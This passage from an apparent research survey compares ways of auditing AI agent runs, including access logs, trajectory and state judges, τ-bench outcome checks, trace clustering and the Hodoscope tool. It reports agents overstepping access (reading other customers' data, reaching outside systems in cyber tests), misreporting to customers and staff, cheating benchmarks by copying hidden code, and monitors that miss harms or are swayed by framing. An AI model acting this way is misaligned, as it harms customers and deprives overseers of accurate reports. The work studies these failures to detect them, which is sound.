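A read returns information without changing the environment. In the earlier notation, if c is a read then T(s, c) = s, so the transition is empty. Run F therefore matches run A on final state, difference and transition sequence, however many tables the snapshots cover. Restoring the database would not undo the privacy breach. Secret leaks made up 17 per cent of the operations in the incidents that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined.

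The usual remedy is to log access separately. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 210 tasks in areas such as finance and healthcare. They took snapshots before and after each run and logged every resource use and every message between agents. Most of the violations they found involved resource access or information passing between agents. Neither needs to change stored data, so snapshots alone could miss many of these violations.

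The access log can then be treated as another store, in which every read leaves a record. For the refund task, a good description is the set of orders and policies the agent read, ignoring sequence and repeat reads. Run C has the same set as A, while F's set also contains order 1002. Combined with the state difference, this description catches E and F without raising a false alarm on B or C. It would raise a false alarm if an agent checked a second policy page out of caution.

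Comparing changes to the environment also misses failed attempts. If an agent tries to send the refund to a stranger's card and the tool refuses, the payment records don't change. Researchers disagree about whether such a run is a violation. *ScopeBench* (2026) counts a call that crosses the boundary as a violation even if the target returns an error. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts an unauthorized action only if it changes something observable.

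The narrower definition makes sense for measuring damage. For deciding whether to trust an agent, failed attempts matter too, because a request that fails with one tool may succeed with another. The environment state can record these attempts. In the travel tasks of *AGIBenchmark* (2026), for example, it includes both the bookings and the requests that the agent sent to the booking system.

### The same call in different states

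The refund call is identical in runs A and D, so an auditor who sees only that call cannot tell which run it belongs to.

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He et al., 2026) measures how much an auditor misses in this position. It uses 100 pairs of office workflows. Both workflows in a pair end with the same action, but company policy permits it in only one of them. The difference might be a missing approval, or restricted information that an earlier step added to a document. In a similar case from a real company, an agent was about to upload a marketing campaign to an outside platform. The upload looked routine, but the draft contained internal pricing information.

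One auditor, a language model, saw the policy and the whole final action, including its arguments and visible content. It flagged 9 per cent of the violations. A second auditor used the same model but also saw the earlier steps and records such as approvals, access rights and sensitivity labels, and reconstructed the relevant state from them. It flagged 96 per cent of the violations and approved 94 per cent of the harmless twins, so it was not flagging everything. With four other models, the first auditor flagged 7 to 13 per cent of the violations and the second flagged 88 to 97 per cent.

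The 9 per cent is a poor guide to how often single actions mislead auditors in practice, because the researchers kept only violations that were invisible in every individual action. The 96 per cent is more informative, since it is evidence that an auditor with the right records can usually identify the violation.

The reconstructed state is a short list of facts relevant to the policy, such as what a document contains, where it is going and whether anyone has approved it, rather than a database snapshot. The "unconfirmed" and "confirmed" states of the refund task's automaton are a simple version of this. This kind of state can catch run D because it includes an approval that the shop's database never records.

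A safeguard with access to the earlier steps may still use them poorly. One rule-based guard received every step but let through 92 per cent of the state-dependent violations. A more capable guard, which used a language model to reason about the run, let through 39 per cent. The two guards differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much reconstructing the state helped.

The state may also affect how likely an agent is to go wrong. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 11 models made unauthorized writes in 22.1 per cent of runs when the target belonged to something larger, such as an email thread or a series of meetings, and in 9.4 per cent when the target had few connections to other records. The tasks differed in other ways too, so these connections may not explain the whole gap.

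The same action can have different effects in different environments. An assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026 describes four incidents in which models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been instructed that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the tests connected to the internet. In a sealed test, the same actions would have reached only practice targets.

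Comparing changes to the environment would have been misleading here in two ways. A snapshot of the test machines would have omitted the harmed systems, because nobody expected the models to reach them. And a sealed test would have shown no outside harm even if the agent had taken the same actions.

To judge an agent, one needs to know what evidence it had when it acted. That evidence is in the transcript, while the environment shows who was harmed. An agent can't be responsible for a connection it has no way of detecting, so it is partly right to say that the models behaved the same in both situations and only the connection differed. But Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real.

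### Two checks on two different runs

Checking only an agent's text seems to miss much of the harm the agent does. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 600 tasks containing attacks, such as instructions hidden in a web page, under four sets of safety instructions, for a total of 12,000 combinations. For each combination, a language model judged whether the agent's reply went along with the attack, and a program checked the sandbox for harmful changes to files, databases and other stores. The program found harm in 347 combinations, and the language model had passed the agent's reply in 291 of these (84 per cent).

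The text check and the sandbox check used separate model calls, so the results do not show that the text check missed 84 per cent of the harms. For the text check, the prompt described the tools but the agent could not use them. For the sandbox check, the researchers called the model again with a different prompt and working tools. The reply that passed the text check was therefore not part of the run that caused the harm. Tian and colleagues also warn against reading the result as a simple failure of the text judge.

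The 84 per cent is also about what we would expect if the two checks were unrelated, because 85 per cent of all combinations passed the text check. The sandbox check found harm in 2.86 per cent of the combinations that passed the text check and 3.05 per cent of those that failed it. So a model's reply without tools was almost no help in predicting whether it would cause harm with them. Researchers have to apply both checks to the same run to find out what a judge misses by reading only the transcript.

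### One judge with different evidence

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared judges that differed only in what they could see. The judging model, the definition of harm and the reasoning setting stayed the same. The trajectory judge read the task, the tool calls and the agent's final message. The state judge could inspect the environment with read-only tools but could not see the tool calls or the final message. A third judge had both kinds of evidence.

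The runs came from three environments: a desktop computer, a file system and a web browser. The desktop runs come from OS-Harm, a collection of 150 recorded agent runs with human labels for harm. The others come from the DecodingTrust-Arena benchmark, where the researchers had agents cause the same harm by different routes, such as copying a stolen file to a different folder. A separate program checked whether the harm had occurred.

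There were 127 harmful runs on which both the trajectory judge and the state judge gave a verdict:

| Environment | Harmful runs | Caught by both | State judge only | Trajectory judge only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 127 | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

Recall is the share of harmful runs that a judge catches. In the fourth column below, a run counts as caught if either of the separate judges flagged it.

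| Environment | Trajectory judge | State judge | Either judge | One judge with both kinds of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 68% | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| Browser | 23% | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| OS-Harm | 67% | 64% | 77% | 69% |

The trajectory judge did worst in the browser, probably because the effect of a click is often harder to see than that of a terminal command, which is usually clear from the command itself. In one case, the agent saved a decoy payment card in place of the user's. The trajectory showed an ordinary write, and only the state showed that the user's card was gone.

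The trajectory judge alone caught ten harms. In eight of them, all from OS-Harm, the agent went along with a harmful instruction but didn't change the environment. The state judge therefore had no change to detect, and it would have none in run F either.

Some of the state judge's errors came from looking only at the end of the run. In one case an agent deleted files, and the judge could not distinguish them from files that had never existed. A snapshot from before the run would have shown that they had existed. In another case, the harmful effect had not yet appeared when the judge looked. The experiment therefore tests only the final state. Comparing the states before and after the run would probably have done somewhat better.

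A missing baseline may also have affected the scoring. One of the two file-system harms that only the trajectory judge caught involved malicious entries in a settings file. The state judge reported that the entries were there before the agent started, and the scoring program's evidence supports this, so the label may be wrong.

The state judge raised more false alarms than the trajectory judge, wrongly flagging 14 of the 86 harmless OS-Harm runs compared with 6. Counting a run as flagged if either judge flagged it gave 15 false alarms. Human annotators had labeled these runs from the trajectory, so a few of the state judge's false alarms could be real harms that the annotators could not see. In the browser, the state judge raised no false alarms, but it gave no verdict on 26 of the 53 harmless runs.

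A single judge given both kinds of evidence caught fewer harms than the two separate judges together in all three environments. The gap was only one or two runs in the file system and the browser, and five in OS-Harm. Setia and colleagues write that the single judge also missed more harms than the state judge. By their own figures, that is true only in the browser, where the single judge missed two harms and the state judge missed one.

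The clearer result is that the judge checked the environment less when it also had the trajectory. On the OS-Harm runs, it made 12.6 tool calls on average, compared with 24.1 for the state judge.

That account can also mislead. In a further test, the researchers kept the agent's command and its effect identical and changed only the wording of the task. The trajectory judge caught 4 of 6 harmful runs when the task asked for a report confirming compliance, but only 1 of 6 when the task also began by stating that the work was authorized. The state judge caught all 6 both times. Six runs are too few to establish the size of the effect, but Anthropic found something similar in its incidents. One of its monitors would have missed the most serious case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

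The samples are all small. Each environment used only one agent model, and the researchers ran each file-system and browser variant only once. They also designed many of the harmful runs, so the overall recall of 78 per cent for the state judge and 60 per cent for the trajectory judge depends on how many runs came from each environment. With more runs like those in OS-Harm, the state judge's lead would shrink or disappear.

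They also did not repeat the judgments, and a language model can give different verdicts on the same evidence. If the same trajectory judge assessed every run twice, its verdicts would probably differ on some runs, and flagging a run if either verdict was harmful would also raise recall. Part of the gain in OS-Harm, where each judge caught several harms that the other missed, may therefore come from having a second judgment. Chance is a much less likely explanation in the browser, where the state judge caught 16 harms that the trajectory judge missed, and the trajectory judge caught none that the state judge missed.

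Setia and colleagues recommend keeping the two verdicts separate and looking more closely at runs where they disagree. In OS-Harm, the judges agreed on 84 per cent of the runs, and 15 per cent of those shared verdicts were wrong. Counting a run as harmful if either judge flagged it gave a verdict on every run, but 20 per cent of those verdicts were wrong. Agreement therefore makes errors less likely but doesn't rule them out, since both judges missed 14 of the 61 harmful runs.

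## Comparing outcomes

Comparing changes to the environment still requires deciding which changes matter. A success check defines this in advance and reduces each run to a single result. Two runs are outcome equivalent if they get the same result. If the check returns only pass or fail, the runs of a task fall into at most two classes.

The failing class usually contains very different runs. If the refund task requires $40 on the original card, run E fails because it sends money to the wrong card, but a run in which the agent does nothing also fails. Differences among passing runs are more worrying for safety, because people rarely investigate a run that passed.

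### How τ-bench-style checks work

In the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench, a program replays the agent's tool calls in a fresh copy of the environment, replays a list of correct actions in another copy, and compares the two databases. According to *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, the databases must match exactly. The agent can take any steps that produce the expected database.

A task can also use four other kinds of check:

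- The final environment must meet certain conditions.
- The agent must have made certain tool calls, in any order.
- Certain pieces of text must appear somewhere in the agent's messages.
- A language model must agree with certain statements about the conversation.

A run passes only if it passes every check its task uses. All 50 airline tasks compare databases, and only 6 also require particular text. All 114 retail tasks compare databases, and 40 also have statements for a language model to judge. Telecom tasks rely on conditions in the final environment.

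If run A's actions are the correct ones for the refund task, only run E fails, because only E leaves a different database. Requiring the text "40" may not catch run G, because the program searches all of the agent's messages. An agent that mentioned $40 earlier can end by reporting $60 and still pass. The program would also accept a message that reported $400, since it contains "40".

In some tasks, the agent should refuse a request, so the correct final database is the same as the original. An agent that never changes anything can pass these tasks without understanding them. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) reports an experiment in which a small trained model stopped making changes altogether but still passed 31.7 per cent of 60 airline runs.

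### The case for comparing only outcomes

A customer who asks for a refund wants the money to arrive and doesn't care which record the agent opened first. Most tasks can be done well in many ways, and nobody can list them all in advance. Anthropic's guide for developers recommends grading what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents often find valid approaches that a test's designers didn't anticipate.

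Checking the steps an agent took can penalize a run that served the customer well. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check runs against them. In the paper's main example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet helps a customer who has seven flight reservations and wants to cancel the duplicates. The agent cancels the right two, and τ² gives the run a full score.

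AgentPex scores the same run 85 out of 100. It flags four subjective or overly polite phrases, four messages that combined text with a tool call, and the agent's failure to look up the reservations again after cancelling them. The extra lookup was a step in a plan that AgentPex had generated. Sharma and colleagues defend it because tool calls can fail silently. In this run, however, both cancellations had worked, and none of these faults harmed the customer.

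Rules about the steps an agent takes can also backfire in training. *RLVP* (2026) describes agents that learned to satisfy a rule like "confirm before calling" by never making the risky calls. Rules that fitted the task better, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, removed this problem. But on average, agents trained with them did no better than agents rewarded only for the outcome. This comparison measured task success, so it doesn't show which agents behaved more safely.

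However, outcome checks can also penalize good alternatives. Cao and colleagues describe a customer with a family emergency who asks to cancel a flight, then to change it, then to add insurance. The airline's policy forbids all three. GPT-5 refuses each request and offers a new booking for $186, which the policy allows, and the customer accepts. The expected database contains no new booking, so the run would have failed if the agent had made it. The run passed only because the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message that accepted the offer, before the agent could book.

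The task's written requirements were only that the agent not cancel or change the existing reservation, and a new booking would have met both. Requiring one exact database state can rule out a valid result, just as requiring a fixed sequence of calls can rule out another valid sequence. The case for comparing outcomes is therefore strongest when the check covers only the results that matter.

### Who decides that an extra read is harmless

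Instead of comparing pass-or-fail results, a language-model judge can decide whether two runs had the same net result. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* uses Gemini Flash-Lite as the judge, which isn't given the benchmark's hidden instructions or either run's pass-or-fail result.

This judge can distinguish between runs that have the same pass or fail result. Across the retail, airline and telecom tasks, it called 95 per cent of pairs equivalent when both runs had passed, but only 40 per cent when both had failed. It also called 22 per cent of pairs equivalent when one run had passed and the other had failed, so its verdicts don't simply subdivide the benchmark's pass and fail groups. The runs came from five models, including GPT-4o mini, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3.

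Here is how the different checks would treat the harmful runs of the refund task:

| Comparison with run A | Harmful runs it separates | Harmful runs it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Database match | E | D, F, G |
| Database match and the text "40" | E, and G if no message contains "40" | D, F, and G otherwise |
| The judge's instructions | E, G | D, and F if the judge considers the read harmless |

The judge should separate G because the instructions treat two runs as different if their final answers disagree on a relevant fact. Run D counts as the same as A because the tools may run in any order. The verdict on F depends on the sentence "Extra harmless reads, checks, confirmations, or explanatory wording never break equivalence."

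Taken literally, this sentence doesn't excuse run F, because reading a stranger's order is not harmless. But the instructions don't define which reads are harmful, and elsewhere they include inspecting extra information in the list of differences to ignore. The judge receives the two transcripts without the shop's policy, and the program shortens the tool results, which may remove the name of the order's owner. The judge would have to infer that order 1002 belongs to someone else and that this matters.

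The test of the judge's accuracy doesn't settle the issue. The researchers compared its verdicts with the databases for 1,365 pairs of retail and airline runs. They counted a pair as equivalent if both runs reached the expected database and as different if only one did. When the judge called a pair equivalent, it was right 88 per cent of the time, and it recognized 93 per cent of the equivalent pairs. By this standard A and F are equivalent, so a judge that treated the extra read as a difference would have scored worse.

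It seems better to decide which reads are acceptable before anyone looks at the runs. *GroundEval* (2026) does this for access control, using rules instead of a judge model. The shop is responsible for both customers' data, so it should set the rule. It could require that an agent read only the orders of the customer in the conversation. This rule would sometimes flag innocent mistakes, such as opening order 1002 because the customer mistyped a number, so a person might still need to review the flagged runs.

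### What successful runs can hide

Cao and colleagues arrived at their figure of 27 to 78 per cent of successes with violations by having GPT-5 judge each run on six points: whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy correctly, made claims that matched its actions, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes, and answered the customer's questions. They counted a success as corrupt if it failed on any point.

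In one GPT-5 run, a customer falsely claims to be a Gold member and demands compensation for a delayed flight. The agent looks up the account, which lists a regular membership, but transfers the case to a human colleague with a summary that begins "Gold member". The colleague could easily grant compensation that the customer isn't owed. The run passes because the check requires only that the agent look up the account and leave the database unchanged.

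Other successful runs misled or overcharged the customer. Kimi-K2-Thinking told a customer that a flight left at 5 p.m. when the airline's data listed 11 p.m. In the same run, the customer's chosen payment method failed and the agent switched to a gift card without asking. In a run by Mistral-Large-3, the agent charged the customer $209 after the customer had agreed to pay $69.

These differences also changed which model looked better. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded in 68 per cent of runs and Kimi-K2-Thinking in 61 per cent. When only successes without a violation counted, Mistral-Large-3 fell to 16 per cent and Kimi-K2-Thinking to 27 per cent.

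The researchers then reviewed all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt successes. They upheld 30 of 32 flags for GPT-5, 34 of 36 for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 60 of 63 for Mistral-Large-3. The judge was usually right when it flagged a run, at least by the researchers' definition. They reviewed only flagged runs, so the result doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

### Why other studies find far fewer violations

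Yu reports much lower figures. In one sample of τ² airline runs, only 1 of 152 successful runs broke a rule. But in those runs a program had checked every call and blocked the ones it classified as forbidden, so few violations were left to find. In another sample, without the blocking, 10 of 189 successful runs broke a rule.

A companion study, *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), better shows how an agent behaves when nobody has trained or forced it to follow the rules. The agent ran on Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model, and broke a rule in 17 of 98 successful airline runs and 52 of 239 successful retail runs. The airline experiments in Yu's other study used Qwen3-8B models trained on rule-abiding runs, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

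Both airline studies count far fewer kinds of violation than Cao and colleagues do. They use 16 written rules for airline tasks, and the companion study uses 11 more for retail. They check only calls that change data, not what the agent reads or tells the customer, so Runs F and G would count as clean, as would the run with the false "Gold member" summary.

The outcome check catches many forbidden changes. The Gemma agent made 234 rule-breaking changes in 250 airline runs, but only 17 of its 98 successful runs contained any. A forbidden change usually leaves the database in the wrong state, so the run fails the check. These results don't show whether the check also catches false statements or improper reads.

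The count of forbidden changes also depends on what a customer's "yes" covers. Yu and colleagues normally require a separate confirmation for each change. If one "yes" can cover several changes the agent announced together, the number of successful runs with a violation falls from 17 to about 9 for airline and from 52 to about 24 for retail. Yu and colleagues think the policy's wording supports the stricter reading. But when a customer has agreed to a list of two changes, making the second without asking again is a minor fault compared with run D.

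On AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions, Yu found a forbidden call in 71 of 570 successful runs. A run counts as successful if the agent completes the user's task, so an agent can pay the user's bill, obey a planted instruction to send money to an attacker, and still pass. In 26 of the 71 runs, however, the forbidden call was the action the user had asked for and was wrongly forbidden. Excluding those runs leaves 45 of 570, or 8 per cent.

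| Study | Successful runs | Share with a violation | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | τ-bench, three models | 27–78% | Any failure on the six points |
| Yu and colleagues | τ² airline and retail | 17% and 22% | Forbidden changes, with a separate "yes" for each change |
| Yu and colleagues | The same runs | About 9% and 10% | Forbidden changes, where one "yes" can cover several |
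| Yu | τ² airline, no blocking | 5% | Forbidden changes |
| Yu | τ² airline, with blocking | 0.7% | Forbidden changes that got past the blocking |
| Yu | AgentDojo | 12% | Forbidden calls, including some the user had requested |

AgentDojo also separately checks whether the attacker achieved their goal. This outcome check is designed for safety, but it misses unsuccessful attempts. In Yu's tests of Qwen3-8B before training, attacks succeeded in 12.4 per cent of runs, while the agent made at least one forbidden call in 37.2 per cent. Some of those calls may again have been legitimate requests that the rules blocked.

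Even a list limited to forbidden changes can have gaps. When Yu and colleagues audited their retail rules, they found that the rules had missed a refund to a card that was neither the original payment method nor a gift card, which is the fault in run E. They added a rule for it and recalculated their results.

In their experiment, a program blocked forbidden calls in the retail tasks. The agent's success rate barely changed, from 52.4 to 50.2 per cent, but rule-breaking changes fell from 188 to 40 over the same number of runs. Anyone who compared only the success rates would have concluded that the blocking did nothing useful.

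### Which violations concern safety

Cao and colleagues disqualify a run for an unanswered question just as they do for a $140 overcharge. They acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk, but their published categories are too broad for anyone else to do so. For example, 13 of GPT-5's 32 flagged airline runs broke the policy through the agent's actions, a category that includes both unauthorized compensation and unnecessary transfers to human staff. The share of successes with a safety violation is probably well below 27 to 78 per cent, but nobody can calculate it without sorting the individual runs.

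One reasonable test is whether the violation exposed someone to a harm they hadn't accepted, or took away a decision that was theirs to make. The overcharge and the unapproved gift card clearly meet this test. The wrong departure time does too, because the customer will plan around it. An overly polite phrase doesn't meet it. Runs D to G all meet the test.

Skipped checks are harder to classify. Failing to confirm that a cancellation worked does no harm if it did work, but the customer pays for the mistake if it didn't. *AGIBenchmark* handles such cases by scoring three things separately: whether the agent reached the goal (G), whether it kept to the permitted process (P), and whether there is enough evidence for the result (E). Each is 0 or 1, and a run is fully acceptable only if their product J = G × P × E is 1. The gap between reaching the goal and being fully acceptable then splits into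 two parts:

G − J = G(1 − P) + GP(1 − E).

The first part is 1 when the agent reached the goal by a forbidden route. The second is 1 when the route was acceptable but the evidence is missing. In the benchmark's code-repair example, the first part is 1 for an agent that tried to write to a protected file, and the second is 1 for an agent that never ran the tests on its finished work. Averaging each part separately over many runs keeps the rate of serious violations distinct from the rate of unverified successes.

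Another approach is to declare in advance which actions are unsafe. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks, 86 of which have rules about forbidden actions, with 125 rules in total. An agent that breaks one scores zero for the task, however well it did the rest. The researchers detect violations using the record of the run, logs kept by the services the agent used, and a snapshot of the final environment.

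The comparison used an ordinary language-model judge as an example of grading that does not audit how the agent did the task. The judge missed 44 per cent of the safety violations that the full method found. It did better on robustness, missing 13 per cent of the failures to recover from errors. The 44 per cent is a share of known violations, so it doesn't show how many successful runs were unsafe. But these violations were actions that the task designers had specifically forbidden, rather than matters of style.

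### Results on newer models

Most of these agents are no longer current. AgentPex's runs came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and Cao and colleagues used models released in 2025. Ye and colleagues tested 14 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models broke the rules of customer-service tasks far less often, so the older percentages may overstate the problem for today's agents on those tasks.

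On harder tasks, newer models still break rules often. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients, using models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those (28 per cent). In 164 runs they lacked a necessary permission, in 126 they acted or made a claim without evidence, and in 88 they did something prohibited. Some runs had more than one fault.

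Claude Opus 5 achieved the required outcomes most often, in 81.6 per cent of its runs, but 36 per cent of those successful runs broke a rule, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Claude Opus 5, because a model that succeeds more often probably has more successes in the hard settings. Across all models, the share of successful runs that broke a rule rose from 11 per cent in the easiest settings to 45 per cent in the hardest.

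Most of the missing permissions concerned the patient's consent, and the rule that agents broke most often protects the patient's privacy. These failures are closer to run F than to a breach of etiquette, and checking only the required outcomes would have missed them all.

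## Grouping runs by clustering

Every comparison so far depends on someone deciding in advance which differences matter, and so does clustering. A clustering algorithm sorts a large collection of runs into groups, called clusters, whose members resemble each other. Nobody has to write a rule for any group, but someone has to choose how to measure resemblance, and that choice determines which differences the algorithm ignores.

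### Trace clustering in process mining

The method comes from process mining, which reconstructs how organizations work from the logs their software keeps. A log contains many cases, such as one customer's repair or one patient's treatment, each an ordered list of events. A program can draw a diagram of the process from the log, but the diagram becomes tangled if the cases differ a lot. Trace clustering, which *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) credits to Greco and colleagues, splits the log into groups of similar cases and draws a diagram for each group.

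In *Trace Clustering in Process Mining*, Song, Günther and van der Aalst (2008) clustered the records of 619 gynecological cancer patients at a hospital in Amsterdam. The hospital's experts could not understand the diagram made from all the records. The largest cluster, with 352 patients, involved only 11 kinds of activity, and the experts recognized most of these patients as referrals already diagnosed at another hospital. Another cluster, with 113 patients, gave a diagram nearly as tangled as the original, but the experts could still tell that these patients had arrived without a diagnosis.

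Trace clustering has three steps: choosing features, choosing a distance and running a clustering algorithm. The features turn each case into a list of numbers, which can be counts of each activity or of each pair of consecutive activities. The distance measures how far apart two lists are. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them. The Hamming distance that Song and colleagues use is the share of features that are zero in one case but not in the other.

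With tool calls as the activities, the runs of the refund task have these distances from run A:

| Run | Tool counts, Euclidean | Tool counts, Hamming | Direct successions, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, E and G | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (harmless swap) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D (refund before confirmation) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| F (extra read) | 1 | 0 | 1 to 1.7 |

No algorithm that works only from the distances can reliably separate two runs at distance 0. The features and the distance together are therefore the abstraction, and the algorithm can only merge runs further. Both choices matter for run F, whose extra read raises the count for get_order from 1 to 2. This changes the Euclidean distance but not the Hamming distance. *Selecting Optimal Trace Clustering Pipelines with AutoML* (2021) likewise treats the conversion of cases into features or similarity scores as one of two main factors in whether clustering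 succeeds.

None of these combinations separates E or G from A, and with direct successions, the harmless run C is exactly as far from A as the harmful run D is. Song and colleagues suggest adding features based on knowledge of the business, such as the value of a shopping basket. A feature recording whether the refund went to the card used for the purchase would separate E from A, but someone would first have to identify that feature as relevant.

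Bose and van der Aalst (2009), in *Context Aware Trace Clustering*, object that counting activities discards their order. They instead compare whole sequences by edit distance, but change the weight of each edit. In their example from a medical imaging system, two cases set up and carry out an examination, while a third moves the equipment. They count five edits between every pair. The two examinations are actually four edits apart, but that is still close to the five edits separating each of them from the unrelated case.

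They instead learn the penalties from the log. Replacing one activity with another carries a small penalty if the two often occur between the same neighbors. In a log of telephone repairs, replacing the start of a simple repair with the start of a complex one scored 5 for similarity, while replacing the end of a repair test with the end of archiving scored −11.

This could hide differences that matter for safety. Suppose the log labels refunds to the original card and refunds to another card as different activities. Both would normally come after the confirmation and before the closing message, so replacing one with the other would add little to the distance. Run E would then be closer to A than under ordinary edit distance.

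### Runs in one cluster can be far apart

*Expert-driven Trace Clustering with Instance-level Constraints* (2021) defines a clustering as a partition of the log, so every run belongs to exactly one cluster. Being in the same cluster is therefore an equivalence relation, unlike being within a certain distance. But two runs in the same cluster can still be far apart.

Suppose thirty runs differ only in how many customers' orders the agent read, from 1 to 30. Because each run differs from the next by only one order, an algorithm that keeps merging the nearest groups can put all thirty in one cluster, although reading 30 orders is a far more serious breach than reading 2. Other algorithms limit how wide a cluster can be, so they have to split the runs somewhere, perhaps between 10 and 11 orders, which puts two nearly identical runs in different clusters.

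Whether two runs share a cluster can also depend on the other runs in the collection. If a chain of similar runs connects two dissimilar ones, removing the runs in the middle would probably put the two ends in different clusters. An abstraction describes each run from that run alone, but a clustering does this only after someone has fixed the clusters. If testers separately cluster runs from two agent versions, cluster 3 in one version may not correspond to cluster 3 in the other.

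*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes an agent-monitoring system that avoids this problem. The system publishes each set of clusters as a fixed version and, in its simplest form, assigns new steps to the nearest existing cluster. But, as Dar acknowledges, an agent's behavior can change over time, so old clusters may fit new runs poorly.

Clustering whole runs also works poorly if the variation is inside every run. According to *Mining Insights*, some logs contain a frequent pattern surrounded by random events, and no grouping of whole cases will reveal that pattern. Agent runs may often be like this. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) found 1,730 different paths among 2,000 runs of a coding agent, even after sorting its commands into a few categories. One response is to group individual actions instead of runs.

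### Hodoscope

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, present a tool that compares the actions of different groups of runs, such as the runs of different models. It is meant to help people find misbehavior that nobody has thought to look for, and it works in four steps:

1. A language model summarizes each tool call and its result in two lines of about ten words each, covering what the agent did and why it probably did it. The instructions tell the model to leave out names of files and libraries.
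2. An embedding model turns each summary into a vector.
3. An algorithm called t-SNE places each action on a flat map, with similar summaries near each other.
4. For each group, the tool estimates how densely its actions cover each part of the map, then subtracts the average density of the other groups.

If there are K groups and f_g(p) is the density of group g at point p, the difference is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) Σ f_h(p),

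where the sum covers every group h other than g. The map shows areas with a positive difference in red. A reviewer clicks on points there, reads the original actions and decides whether anything is wrong. The tool can also list actions for review, favoring those that are distinctive and unlike the ones already listed.

Zhong and colleagues used Hodoscope to find a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a software library. In a comparison of 15 models, MiniMax-M2.5 stood out for commands that read the library's version history, which made up 163 of its 940 actions. The benchmark had left the old versions in place, so the agent could copy the missing code from them. After the maintainers erased the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 per cent, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each.

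These scores are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests the test had only 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from 8 successes to 3, while each of the others lost 2, and some of those smaller losses could be chance. The evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 is stronger because its actions show the copying and it took almost four times as long once it could no longer copy. Comparing outcomes would have missed this, since copied code passes the tests.

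A language-model judge might have missed it too. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar command from another benchmark, it called the command "a routine investigation step" and recognized the problem only after they described the trick. This is one example, so it doesn't show how often judges make that mistake.

To measure how much each part of the tool contributes, the researchers counted how many listed actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed problem. They used three test cases: Commit0, ImpossibleBench, and runs of a model called iQuest-Coder on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. Agents can pass ImpossibleBench only by cheating, and iQuest-Coder could read the version history in its SWE-bench runs. The figures are averages over ten repeats.

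| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| With older, cheaper models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Removing the summaries moved the first problem from rank 3 to rank 31 in the iQuest runs, which is no better than random order. Raw commands are full of project names, so without summaries the map probably groups actions by project instead of by purpose. On the other two test cases, the rank worsened from 1 to 3 and from 4 to 8. Those results are only weak evidence that summaries help there, because they varied widely between repeats, with standard deviations of 3 and 7.

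Comparing groups mattered mainly on ImpossibleBench, where the cheating the researchers counted made up 1.1 per cent of actions. It was more common in the other two cases, where it probably formed a dense cluster within its own group. The researchers used HDBSCAN to find actions that fitted badly into the other groups' clusters. This method also favors one-off oddities, and in the iQuest runs it did worse than random order even though the researchers had tuned it using the right answers.

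All these ranks are for a reviewer who is already looking at the right group. Someone who didn't suspect MiniMax-M2.5 would have to check the lists for other models too. Even so, Zhong and colleagues made each discovery in less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions, far less than it takes to read the runs.

Once reviewers have found a pattern, they can describe it to a judge, but this doesn't always help. Six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench improved two older judges. But at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, GPT-5.4-mini caught 86 per cent of the cheating runs without the examples and 58 per cent with them. The examples may have made it focus less on other kinds of cheating.

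### Turning runs into state machines

Hodoscope treats each action separately, so it loses their order. Cho and colleagues keep some of the order by building a finite automaton from a log of runs:

1. They label every message, for example with the name of the tool it calls, and combine the sequences of labels into a tree. Two runs share a branch until their labels first differ.
2. They merge all points in the tree that come right after the same label. This leaves one state for each label, plus a starting state.
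3. They remove any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

A run's replay fitness is the share of its steps that the automaton can follow. Suppose the labels are tool names and the log contains many runs like A and C, where the refund always comes directly after the confirmation request. The automaton then cannot follow run D, which goes straight from get_policy to issue_refund.

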